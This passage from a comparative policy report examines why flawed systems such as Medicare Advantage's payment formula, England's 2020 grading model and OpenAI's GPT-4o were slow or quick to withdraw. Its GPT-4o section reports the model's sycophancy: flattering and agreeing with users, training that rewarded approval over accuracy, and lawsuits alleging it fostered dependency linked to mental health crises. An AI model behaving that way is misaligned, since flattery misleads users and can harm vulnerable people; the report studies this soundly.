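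The same month, CMS made its quality bonuses more generous. The change will give insurers more than $18 billion over ten years, according to *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). MedPAC has long wanted Congress to replace these bonuses because it thinks they are a poor guide to the quality of care.

### What members would lose from a correction

Tullock's transitional gains trap describes shareholders' position well. Those who bought Humana shares in 2025 paid a price that reflected the Medicare Advantage payments investors expected, and they lost money when CMS proposed to restrain those payments.

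Members benefit from the formula through rebates, which reached a record average of $222 per member per month in 2026. Insurers expect to spend about 38 percent of this on services that Medicare doesn't cover, such as dental care, and most of the rest on lowering members' charges and premiums, while keeping 10 percent for administration and profit. In MedPAC's focus groups, members say these benefits are the main reason they chose a private plan. Many have built their household budgets around them, so a cut would hurt them even though they never profited from the formula as insurers did.

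The evidence suggests that members bear only part of any payment cut. In testimony to Congress, Fiedler (2025) estimated that about 50 cents of each additional dollar paid to insurers goes into extra benefits. Members' share was smaller when V28 cut payments. KFF cites an analysis of V28's first two years in which insurers reduced benefits or raised members' costs by only 17 to 24 percent of the expected loss. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that helped to fund KFF's brief, told CMS that insurers had absorbed over three quarters of the loss.

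The $22 billion attributed to coding in 2026 comes to about $630 per member. If that money were removed and members bore 17 to 24 percent of the cut, each would lose roughly $107 to $151 a year through reduced benefits or higher costs. At 50 percent, the loss would be about $315. Members would recover some of this, because excess payments raise the premium that almost everyone in Medicare pays. MedPAC estimates that the full $76 billion in excess payments adds $175 a year to each person's premiums, so removing the coding share might save each person about $50.

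Some members would lose more than the average. Plans for people with special needs, most of whom have low incomes, receive $275 a month in rebates and spend most of it on services Medicare does not cover. Many members also cannot afford the private policies that would cover their costs in traditional Medicare. But nobody knows how much members use many of the extra benefits, so members may lose less than a dollar in value for each dollar cut from them.

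Insurers may also pass on more of the loss over time. *Here's how much insurers are cutting Medicare Advantage plans for 2027* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that they continued to withdraw plans for 2027. Yet CMS expects average premiums to fall by 16 percent, according to *CMS projects Medicare Advantage premiums to decline by 16% in 2027* (Minemyer, 2026). Neither development shows whether AHIP's warnings were right, because the warnings concerned a 0.09 percent increase that CMS abandoned, and a plan can lower its premium while reducing its benefits.

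The trap therefore explains the politics of Medicare Advantage better than its economics. Insurers absorbed most of the V28 cut, which they could not have done if competition had turned all of their gains into benefits. But their warnings to members help them politically even when members would bear only a fifth of the loss, because 35 million people would notice losing a dental benefit. People in traditional Medicare pay up to $14.61 a month towards the overpayments and get none of the extra benefits, but few of these people are likely to know it. Insurers are also much easier to organise, in Olson's terms, than people in traditional Medicare, because three companies cover 58 percent of Medicare Advantage members.

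V28 still went ahead over three years, and average rebates were at a record high by the end. CMS had the legal power to change the model, and unlike the Michigan agency, it was saving public money by doing so. The phase-in also spread the loss over three annual rounds of bids, which gave insurers time to adjust their prices before the full cut took effect.

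## GPT-4o: withdrawing an AI model whose users liked its fault

Members of Medicare Advantage plans benefit from the payment formula, but few ever see it at work. GPT-4o's users dealt with the faulty system directly, and some liked it partly because of its fault. GPT-4o is a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024 to run its chatbot, ChatGPT. It tended to flatter people and agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI undid an especially flattering update within days, but removing the model itself from ChatGPT took two attempts and just over six months.

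GPT-4o fits the definition of an automated decision system only loosely, because a chatbot doesn't make decisions about debts or payments. But it is the only case here in which people exposed to the fault campaigned to keep the system.

### How training can reward flattery

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. It can arise from ordinary training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in roughly these steps:

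1. OpenAI takes a base model and trains it on good answers that people or existing models have written.
2. The model answers a large number of prompts.
3. OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, which measure such things as whether it is correct, safe and popular with users.
4. OpenAI adjusts the model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. These invented numbers show how a model can learn to flatter without anyone at the company wanting it to.

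### The April 2025 update

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its usual tests did not reveal the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test users liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

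Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version, known internally as HH, was too eager to praise users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

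OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about the model's absurd praise, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. They began a full rollback on Monday and completed it in about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the reversal on 29 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said that it would let behaviour problems block a launch.

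The rollback removed the worst version, but the model was still too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. They report that OpenAI kept this version because an older one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

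### Removal and return in August

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. On prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). The company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction.

OpenAI gave users no time to adjust. It retired GPT-4o and several other models in its consumer apps at the moment GPT-5 arrived, which surprised the technology blogger Willison (2025). However, a spokesperson told Sherwood News that older models would stay available on some of the more expensive plans (*OpenAI releases its long-awaited flagship model GPT-5*).

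Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and Altman gave way the next day. He said in a post, reproduced by Willison, that subscribers to Plus, the cheapest paid plan, could keep using GPT-4o while OpenAI watched how many did. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reported that access returned over the weekend. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users by 13 August, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Those users were paying between $20 and $200 a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Users on the free plan did not get the model back.

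OpenAI then restricted the restored model. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. In effect, OpenAI had suspended GPT-4o in some of the conversations where flattery could do the most harm. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that this switching became a separate grievance.

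### The final withdrawal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its stated reasons were that newer models now had the warmth and creative support users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not give sycophancy or safety as a reason.

The 0.1 percent figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. OpenAI did not say which users it had counted, but if it included people on the free plan, most of the people counted had been unable to select the model since August. The figure also doesn't measure how much the remaining users relied on GPT-4o.

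OpenAI gave users less notice for GPT-4o (15 days) than it gave in May 2026 for two other models, GPT-4.5 (30 days) and o3 (90 days). Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI still offers GPT-4o to developers who build its models into their own software. But on 17 February the company withdrew the developer version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. Wu writes that, as of August 2026, the newest unchanging version still on offer dated from November 2024. That version predates the updates of March and April 2025 that drew the complaints about flattery.

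### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. He had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the April update. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A suit filed on 6 November blames ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o for the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

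The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped 12 suits over ChatGPT so that one court could manage them together. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, says the suits arise from GPT-4o. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original motion involve deaths, including those of two minors. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed the product to create dependency through "heightened sycophancy", humanlike mannerisms and a memory for intimate details. The order makes no finding on whether ChatGPT caused any of the harm. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law announced three more suits that it expected to join the group, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

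On 30 January, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, the judge heard the request to group the cases. The dates alone don't show that the lawsuits prompted the decision, but the lawsuits may have made it easier. By January 2026 the allegations were already public, so OpenAI had less reason to fear that a withdrawal would alert new claimants, which is the deterrent in Ben-Shahar's model.

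OpenAI can replace the model, but it can't reverse a conversation that has already influenced someone, so unwinding a chatbot's effects can hardly mean more than paying compensation.

### Two readings of the protest

On one reading, the protesters were defending a harmful fault. A person whose chatbot keeps agreeing with them may find it unusually understanding and may struggle to notice the harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. An OpenAI employee was harsher in a November 2025 post that Wu quotes, calling GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoping it would die soon.

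There is evidence of serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how common the problem was, or how many of the crises would have happened anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely or distressed people may also use a chatbot more. Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two models found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems.

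Users may instead have had good reasons to value GPT-4o. Some had built their work around it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a creative professional who called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Some complaints about GPT-5 were also correct. Altman admitted that a fault in the software that chose between versions of GPT-5 had made it seem "way dumber" on its first day. One commenter in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions to the switch, complained that the new model contradicted itself.

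OpenAI's conduct lends this reading some support, because the company treated warmth as separable from flattery. It released GPT-5 with four optional personalities, all of which met its internal standard on sycophancy. Search Engine Journal reported that the company then worked on a default tone that would be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

Two studies of #keep4o posts on the social network X show what the protesters said they valued. Lai examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and found 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could be counted in two categories.

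| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Attachment was therefore a more common reason than practical help, but neither study can show which reading is right. Both cover only people who used a protest hashtag, and Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts. Neither study tested whether the people posting had received sycophantic answers or been harmed. Wu also used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts.

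Both readings are probably true of some users, and even of the same user at different times. A model that comforts someone after a bereavement may also endorse that person's bad business idea. Users complained about the most flattering version in April, which suggests that they did not simply want flattery.

### Why one withdrawal took days and the other months

OpenAI ran both versions on its own systems and could switch off either one. The main differences were in what users had come to depend on and what they would get instead.

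| | April 2025 update | GPT-4o as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before OpenAI first withdrew it | 3 days | 451 days as the default |
| What users got instead | The version they had used the week before | GPT-5, a new model with a cooler tone |
| What protesting users wanted | Removal | Restoration |
| Time to complete the withdrawal | About 2 days | 190 days |

The April update was available to hundreds of millions of people, but almost none of them had time to get used to it. In both April and August, protesters wanted the version they already knew, and OpenAI restored it. That version was less sycophantic than its replacement in April but more sycophantic in August.

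The way OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August may have made the protest worse. In Lai's sample, 28 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15 percent of the others. Among posts that described the change as forced, the share was 52 percent, but there were only 31 of these. OpenAI gave two weeks' warning before the final withdrawal in February 2026, but users protested again, and Wu found that posting peaked around that time.

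OpenAI did not reverse that decision, even though the protest on X was larger than in August. It had already changed the default, which moved most people to newer models, and made those models warmer. User attachment delayed the withdrawal by about six months, which is short compared with the delays in the other cases.

### What is known about the commercial motive

OpenAI had a commercial reason to like the April update. By then, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that test users were more likely to return daily to HH than to the other versions. OpenAI has said only that it launched the update because test users liked it. A spokesperson said the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Nobody outside the company knows how much the return rate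 influenced the launch.

The company's later decisions are mixed evidence of whether commercial interests guided it. It withdrew HH within days despite the test results, and later released a less sycophantic model knowing that this could lower user satisfaction somewhat. But it restored GPT-4o only for paying users. That could mean it feared losing subscribers, or that it did not want to pay to offer an old model to everyone.

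The subscription revenue at risk was probably modest for a company of OpenAI's size. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1 percent of them would be 800,000 people. At $20 a month each, they would bring in $16 million a month, which OpenAI would have lost only if all of them had cancelled. OpenAI has not published how many cancelled or what it cost to keep the model running.

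OpenAI still wanted a friendly chatbot after it lost interest in GPT-4o. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI could pursue that goal by making its newer models warmer, so it did not need to keep GPT-4o.

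## Systems that were cancelled, and what made the difference

OpenAI took about six months to withdraw GPT-4o, and the other systems described so far took years to retire or repair. All seven attract attention because they were hard to fix, so these cases alone can't show whether profit caused the difficulty. Just as many people may have profited from systems that ended quickly. Several collections of cancelled systems allow a rough comparison, although the researchers who assembled them didn't measure who profited.

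### Sixty-one cancelled public systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes 61 automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled. The Data Justice Lab, a research group, found them between February and September 2020 by asking experts in different countries for examples and searching news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. The researchers chose the countries partly by which languages they could read. Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America, 10 in the United Kingdom, 11 in the rest of Europe, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. About half concerned policing and law, and 12 concerned welfare administration and fraud.

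| Stage at which the system ended | Systems |
|---|---|
| Development or investigation | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After the system went into use | 31 |
| Ban or moratorium in advance | 18 |

By this count, governments stopped almost half of the systems before using them. But many of the 18 advance bans concerned facial recognition, which some of the police forces may already have tried through outside suppliers. Of the 43 systems not banned in advance, 31, or 72 percent, were already in use when they ended.

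The researchers also recorded why each system ended. Most systems had more than one reason.

| Reason for cancellation | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
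| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

In nine of the 19 "legal action" cases, city councils passed bans. The other ten were legal challenges. Eight of these succeeded, one was still undecided, and one ended when the government dropped the system before a court reviewed it.

The categories don't show who gained from a system or who lost money when it ended. An agency that doubted a system's effectiveness may have concluded that the system would never deliver the promised savings, but the counts don't distinguish that motive from concern about errors.

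Redden and colleagues warn that their list may be incomplete and that desk research can't establish every reason for a decision. They found the influence of media coverage particularly hard to trace. The sample also contains no systems that governments kept. If journalists criticised those as often, the 24 critical investigations would not be evidence that publicity helps to end a system.

The sample includes both Robodebt and MiDAS. The study counts MiDAS as stopped in 2015, when only its automatic fraud findings ended, so a "cancelled" system may only have been suspended.

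### Abandonment and repair

Comparing cancelled systems with surviving ones is more useful for explaining what made the difference. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined campaigns against 40 algorithms, of which organisations had abandoned 24 and were still using 16.

The researchers define abandonment as a decision, by people with authority over an algorithm, to stop developing, deploying or using it because of actual or potential harm. This excludes systems that an organisation dropped purely to save money. Repair means changing the algorithm, or the policies around it, and continuing to use it. Epic, for example, released a redesigned version of its sepsis prediction model after independent researchers found flaws in the one hospitals were using. By the same definition, the US government repaired its Medicare Advantage formula when it adopted V28.

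Johnson and colleagues divide the process into six stages, which can overlap, repeat or be missing altogether:

1. **Discovery:** people learn that the algorithm exists or that it may cause harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics test its results or investigate how the organisation designed it.
3. **Dissemination:** they publicise their findings through the press, protests or social media.
4. **Dialogue:** the owner answers its critics, in public or in court.
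5. **Decision:** the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair the algorithm, abandon it or leave it alone.
6. **Death:** the organisation moves to another process, and people the algorithm harmed may seek redress.

A system can be cancelled soon after it comes to public attention and still have affected people for years. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about Oregon's tool for predicting child maltreatment, the state decided to drop it. By then, the state had been piloting the tool on families for four years.

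Most of the organisations that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Cases that depended on courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they secured a settlement. After abandoning an algorithm, most organisations did not reconsider its past decisions.

Consumer products generally ended sooner than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. GPT-4o fits this pattern, although many of its most vocal users wanted to keep it. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to abandon than algorithms that other processes depended on. When a court ruled against an algorithm that allocated home care in Arkansas, officials had to scramble for another way to assess people. The Post Office's dependence on Horizon was a more extreme case.

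These patterns come from a small sample that the researchers chose partly because the cases were well documented, so 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if even one customer dropped it. PredPol, which predicts where crime will occur, qualified even though dozens of US cities had contracts with its maker.

The researchers noted what some owners hoped to gain, such as lower healthcare spending or higher rents, but did not measure whether they gained it. The researchers relied on public records and suspected that organisations had other, undisclosed reasons, including pressure from shareholders and financial forecasts. Money could therefore have influenced many of these decisions without appearing in the data.

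### Money and ready alternatives

Two studies from 2026 come closer to addressing the role of money. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 disputes, some of them from the sample of 40, and concluded that an institution's own costs can matter at least as much as the strength of the criticism.

Four of the disputes ended in the year they began. They concerned Stanford University's method of allocating Covid-19 vaccines, a South Korean chatbot, an American charity's chatbot for people with eating disorders, and the model that set exam grades in England in 2020. In each case the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular institution, and that institution had an easy alternative.

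Some disputes moved more slowly. In São Paulo, the authorities argued that abandoning facial recognition on the metro would cost more than keeping it. Google's contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government prevented the company from withdrawing, despite employees' protests. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its formula for home care budgets but had not finished by 2026.

These comparisons support the idea that institutions resist cancelling systems when stopping is expensive. But Pi and colleagues group commercial interests with past investment and contractual duties, so their findings can't separate the effect of profit from the effect of the cost of leaving. Their sample also over-represents disputes that attracted public attention.

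Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, compared public records with what developers told them. In a database of incidents and controversies, they found 91 abandoned AI systems, 77 of which had already been in use. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, and a shortage of money or other resources to only 4. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 17 projects that their organisations had abandoned or, in the practitioners' view, should have. Resources were a factor in 9 of these projects, and ethical concerns in 3.

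The survey is too small to give reliable percentages, and it mostly covers projects that had not reached the public. An incident database will naturally contain many ethical complaints. Still, the gap suggests public accounts understate financial reasons. Critics of Alpaca, a Stanford language model, objected that it produced misinformation, but when Stanford withdrew the model, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

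One system in the 61-system study ended fairly early despite a large vendor contract. In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year agreement with IBM to automate applications for food stamps, public health insurance and other benefits. After complaints about lost documents, long waits and wrongful refusals, the governor cancelled the $1.3 billion contract in October 2009. The state eventually won a long court battle with IBM. IBM had a strong interest in the contract, but the state was willing to accept the consequences of ending it. The case shows that a vendor's income alone is not always enough to keep a system running, but one case can't show how often that income causes delay.

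### The English exam grades of August 2020

In 2020, the British government withdrew England's A-level grading model four days after students received their results. Most applicants to English universities take A-level exams at about 18. The government had cancelled that year's exams because of Covid-19 and wanted the grades to follow a similar pattern to those of earlier years.

The exams regulator, Ofqual, designed the replacement. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method, which worked roughly like this:

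1. Teachers estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject.
2. The model predicted how many of each grade a school should receive in that subject, based on the school's past results and its current students' earlier attainment.
3. Exam boards used the ranking to decide which students received those grades.
4. Where a school had few students in a subject, the model gave more weight to the teachers' estimates.

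Suppose 20 students take history at a school whose record predicts one A* (the highest grade), three As and six Bs. Their teachers recommend three A*s and five As. The student ranked third falls from A* to A, and the student ranked fifth from A to B. If this year's class is unusually good in a way that earlier results don't show, the model can't adjust for it.

Ofqual overrode teachers' estimates because they would have raised the share of A-level grades at A* from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how students would perform on a good day. With the model, the share at A or above still rose by 2.4 percentage points, so the grades were not harsh on average. The problem was how the model distributed them. Ofqual reported that 96.4 percent of grades were within one grade of the teacher's estimate, but a single grade can decide whether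 a student gets a university place.

#### Who gained and who lost

The grading model mainly benefited those who wanted grades to keep their value, such as universities, employers and students from other years. Their interest was real but indirect, and few had reason to campaign for it. Lower grades also did not raise money through penalties or help fill a budget gap.

Officials did have reputations at stake. The day before the results, Ofqual called its approach "the fairest way" for students to move on (*Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020*, 2020). Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, had said that using teachers' assessments "degrades every single exam result" (Lough, *U-turn will mean A-level and GCSE teacher grades stand*, 2020). Despite these public commitments, the model was dropped in less than a week.

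Every A-level student received results on the same day, so those who had done worse than expected were easy to find and could complain together. In Michigan, by contrast, people had faced their accusations one at a time.

The model also harmed students from across society. In *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), Ofqual found that it adjusted grades by similar amounts for richer and poorer students overall. Better-off students faced larger adjustments at the top two grades, and poorer students faced larger ones at lower grades. Some of the families harmed therefore had political influence, which many of the people caught by the welfare systems lacked.

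In Ben-Shahar's model, the risk of alerting new claimants deters withdrawal. That risk did not apply here, because these students already knew that an algorithm had helped to set their grades. The government also had no earlier years of decisions to reopen.

#### A substitute already on file

Exam boards had held the teachers' estimates since June, so they could issue new grades without assessing anyone again. On 17 August, England followed Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in deciding to use teachers' grades. In *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, Williamson said the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

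Schools received the revised A-level grades on 19 August, according to the UK government's *Cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020* (2020). The next day, students received results for GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16, under the new rule. The government suspended the model, replaced it and reversed its decisions within six days of the first results.

Students kept whichever grade was higher, so the change lowered no one's result. Otherwise, students whose grades the model had raised would likely have opposed it. A refund scheme for false debts cannot avoid losses in this way, because the treasury must give up money.

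Teachers' grades were an available and popular substitute, but they were not clearly more accurate. The government and the regulator had warned that relying on them could inflate results and "devalue" them, according to Tes' *What they said* (2020). Part of that harm fell on students in other years, who had little reason to protest in August 2020. The withdrawal may also have made officials more cautious. In *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, Britain's statistics regulator worried that public bodies had become less willing to use statistical models for fear of a backlash.

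The lack of profit probably made the withdrawal easier, but this case can't show how much it mattered. The people who lost out were visible, a substitute was ready, few past decisions had accumulated, and students needed their grades before the university year began. Any of these could have hastened the withdrawal even if the model had been saving the government money.

### Pilots that ended before full use

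Los Angeles County stopped a child protection system before it affected any family. In 2014 the county worked with SAS, which also supplied fraud detection software to Michigan, on a tool called AURA. It scored the risk that a child already known to the authorities would come to serious harm. The county tested it only on old reports of abuse and neglect.

The test of AURA produced a false positive rate of 95 percent. Michael Nash, who led the county's Office of Child Protection, wrote that so many false alarms could overwhelm the service. He also objected that SAS kept the model's workings secret, so the county couldn't see how different facts affected a family's score. The county dropped AURA but continued to explore predictive tools.

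Outsiders can sometimes test a system themselves. When Missouri published plans for an algorithm to allocate home care, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients. Johnson and colleagues list the algorithm among those that their owners abandoned before they could do harm, and credit the early public notice for this.

A system is easier to cancel during a pilot because nobody is owed a refund for a wrong decision and few other processes depend on the system. A pilot doesn't have to be short. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a predictive policing system for four years and commissioned an independent review before deciding against it.

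But a pilot can prevent harm only if the people in charge are still free to act on a bad result. Robodebt's pilot also produced clear warning signs, but the government had already put the savings in its budget and went ahead with the scheme.

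## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much profit explains

The table compares the seven cases. Refunds include compensation.

| Case | Who gained | Who lost | First documented warning | Suspension | First refunds | Replacement | What forced the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Treasury, on paper | Benefit recipients | November 2014 | November 2019 | 2020 | Closed June 2020 | Solicitor-General's opinion, with a court case pending |
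| Income apportionment | Nobody consistently | Recipients with inflated debts | October 2020 | December 2020 | 2026, for those who apply | December 2020 | A law passed for another reason |
| Dutch childcare allowance | Benefits office | Parents | 2009 | Late 2019 | 2020 | New rule December 2019; allowance continues | Pressure from parliament and a court's change of mind |
| MiDAS | Michigan's penalty account | Unemployed workers | 2014 | August 2015 | By 2017 | November 2026 | Probably a lawsuit and press coverage |
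| Horizon | Post Office and Fujitsu | Branch managers | By 2010 | Prosecutions 2015; presumed debts 2019 | December 2019 | Not finished | Managers' group lawsuit |
| Medicare Advantage | Insurers and their members | Taxpayers and people in traditional Medicare | By 2010 | None | Small audit recoveries | Formula revised from 2024 | CMS's own decision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI and users who liked it | Users harmed by flattery | April 2025 | April 2025, one update only | None | February 2026 | Users' complaints, then OpenAI's own decision |

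Several of these entries are judgement calls. The Australian legal magazine LSJ dates the legal advice against averaging to November 2014, before Robodebt existed. The Dutch date is when the State Advocate advised in favour of smaller cuts but did not call the harsher rule unlawful. Sandra Palmen was the first person in the benefits office to write plainly that the office had acted wrongly, in March 2017. The Horizon date is based on Williams's finding about what staff knew, or should have known, while the original version was in use.

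People also disagree about what forced Robodebt to end. The Prime Minister of Australia credits the Federal Court with stopping it, but the responsible minister had already ordered a halt after the Solicitor-General's opinion.

### What the intervals show

| Case | Warning to suspension | Suspension to first refunds | Warning to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 5 years | About a year or less | 5 years 7 months |
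| Income apportionment | 2 months | More than 5 years | 2 months |
| Dutch childcare allowance | About 10 years | About a year or less | About 10 years, for the rule only |
| MiDAS | 8 to 20 months | Up to about 2 years | About 12 years |
| Horizon | At least 5 years | About 4 years | At least 16 years so far |
| Medicare Advantage | No suspension | Not applicable | At least 14 years to the V28 revision |
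| GPT-4o | Days, for one update | No refunds | About 10 months |

Across these cases, larger gains don't consistently go with longer delays. Medicare Advantage combines by far the largest sums with a very slow repair, but the other cases don't fit that pattern. The Dutch office had to recoup €25 million a year and kept its rule for a decade. Michigan's agency stopped its automatic findings less than two years after the first warnings, in a year when the state's penalty account took in $47.7 million. Robodebt's booked savings averaged about A$600 million a year, but it lasted half as long after its first warning as the Dutch rule did.

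This test is crude. It should compare the gain with the budget of whoever could stop the system, because a sum that is trivial to a finance ministry can pay for a hundred jobs in one office. The ranking also depends on the starting date. The Dutch delay is ten years by the count used here, but about two and a half if counted from Palmen's memo.

The gap between suspension and refunds is more informative. Refunds began within about a year in Australia and the Netherlands, where the government had already lost the legal argument when it stopped. They took longer where the operator had stopped without conceding much: up to two years in Michigan, four for the branch managers and more than five for apportionment. The model of the decision to stop predicts this pattern, because stopping quietly prompts few claims over past decisions. However, the two governments that paid soonest after stopping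 had spent years avoiding a clear legal answer or following one that favoured them.

Profit from the flaw explains almost nothing about why the slowest replacements took so long, because Michigan and the Post Office kept their software for years after they stopped making the faulty decisions.

### Obstacles that recur

Income that had already been counted was an obstacle to retiring the system in Robodebt, the Dutch case and Medicare Advantage. This can happen even when nobody makes a real profit. Robodebt's forecast savings still supported the budget even though the scheme lost money. In Michigan, the obstacle appeared too late to delay the system's suspension, though it could have slowed the refunds.

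In Robodebt, the Dutch allowance, Horizon and apportionment, liability grew with each decision. The liability mostly delayed efforts to undo those decisions, though Dutch officials also used it as a reason to keep collecting. Legislatures and courts can reduce such liability without correcting any decisions. Michigan's six-month deadline removed many of the oldest claims, and the Australian parliament's validation law removed most of the liability for apportionment.

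In four cases, the organisation that gained from the system also controlled the evidence against it. Australian officials held the legal advice on Robodebt, and the Dutch benefits office held Palmen's memo. Fujitsu owned the Horizon code that the Post Office could not inspect. American insurers hold the medical charts that would show which diagnoses are unsupported. OpenAI similarly held the data on how often test users returned, but the public could see the flattery for itself, which may be one reason OpenAI withdrew the April update within days.

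Dependence on a supplier delayed replacement in the Horizon and MiDAS cases. This can happen even when the supplier does not resist being replaced. Fujitsu was reluctant to continue with Horizon, but the Post Office still could not leave.

In the Medicare Advantage and GPT-4o cases, sharing the gains with many people helped make the flawed systems harder to retire. OpenAI's users won GPT-4o a reprieve of about six months by complaining directly. Medicare Advantage members have done less on their own behalf, but insurers can cite members' dental benefits as a reason to keep the system, which they could not do with shareholders' profits.

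Apportionment is a useful check on this list because it had no booked savings, vendor or grateful users. Services Australia still took more than five years to offer redress, as the growing stock of old decisions was enough to cause the delay.

### Four rival explanations

#### Officials believed the system was lawful

This explains income apportionment much better than profit does, because staff had misread the law and their errors ran in both directions. But it does not explain why the agency kept collecting old debts for three years after senators first questioned the method. By then the government stood to lose money from refunds, though it had never set out to profit from the mistake.

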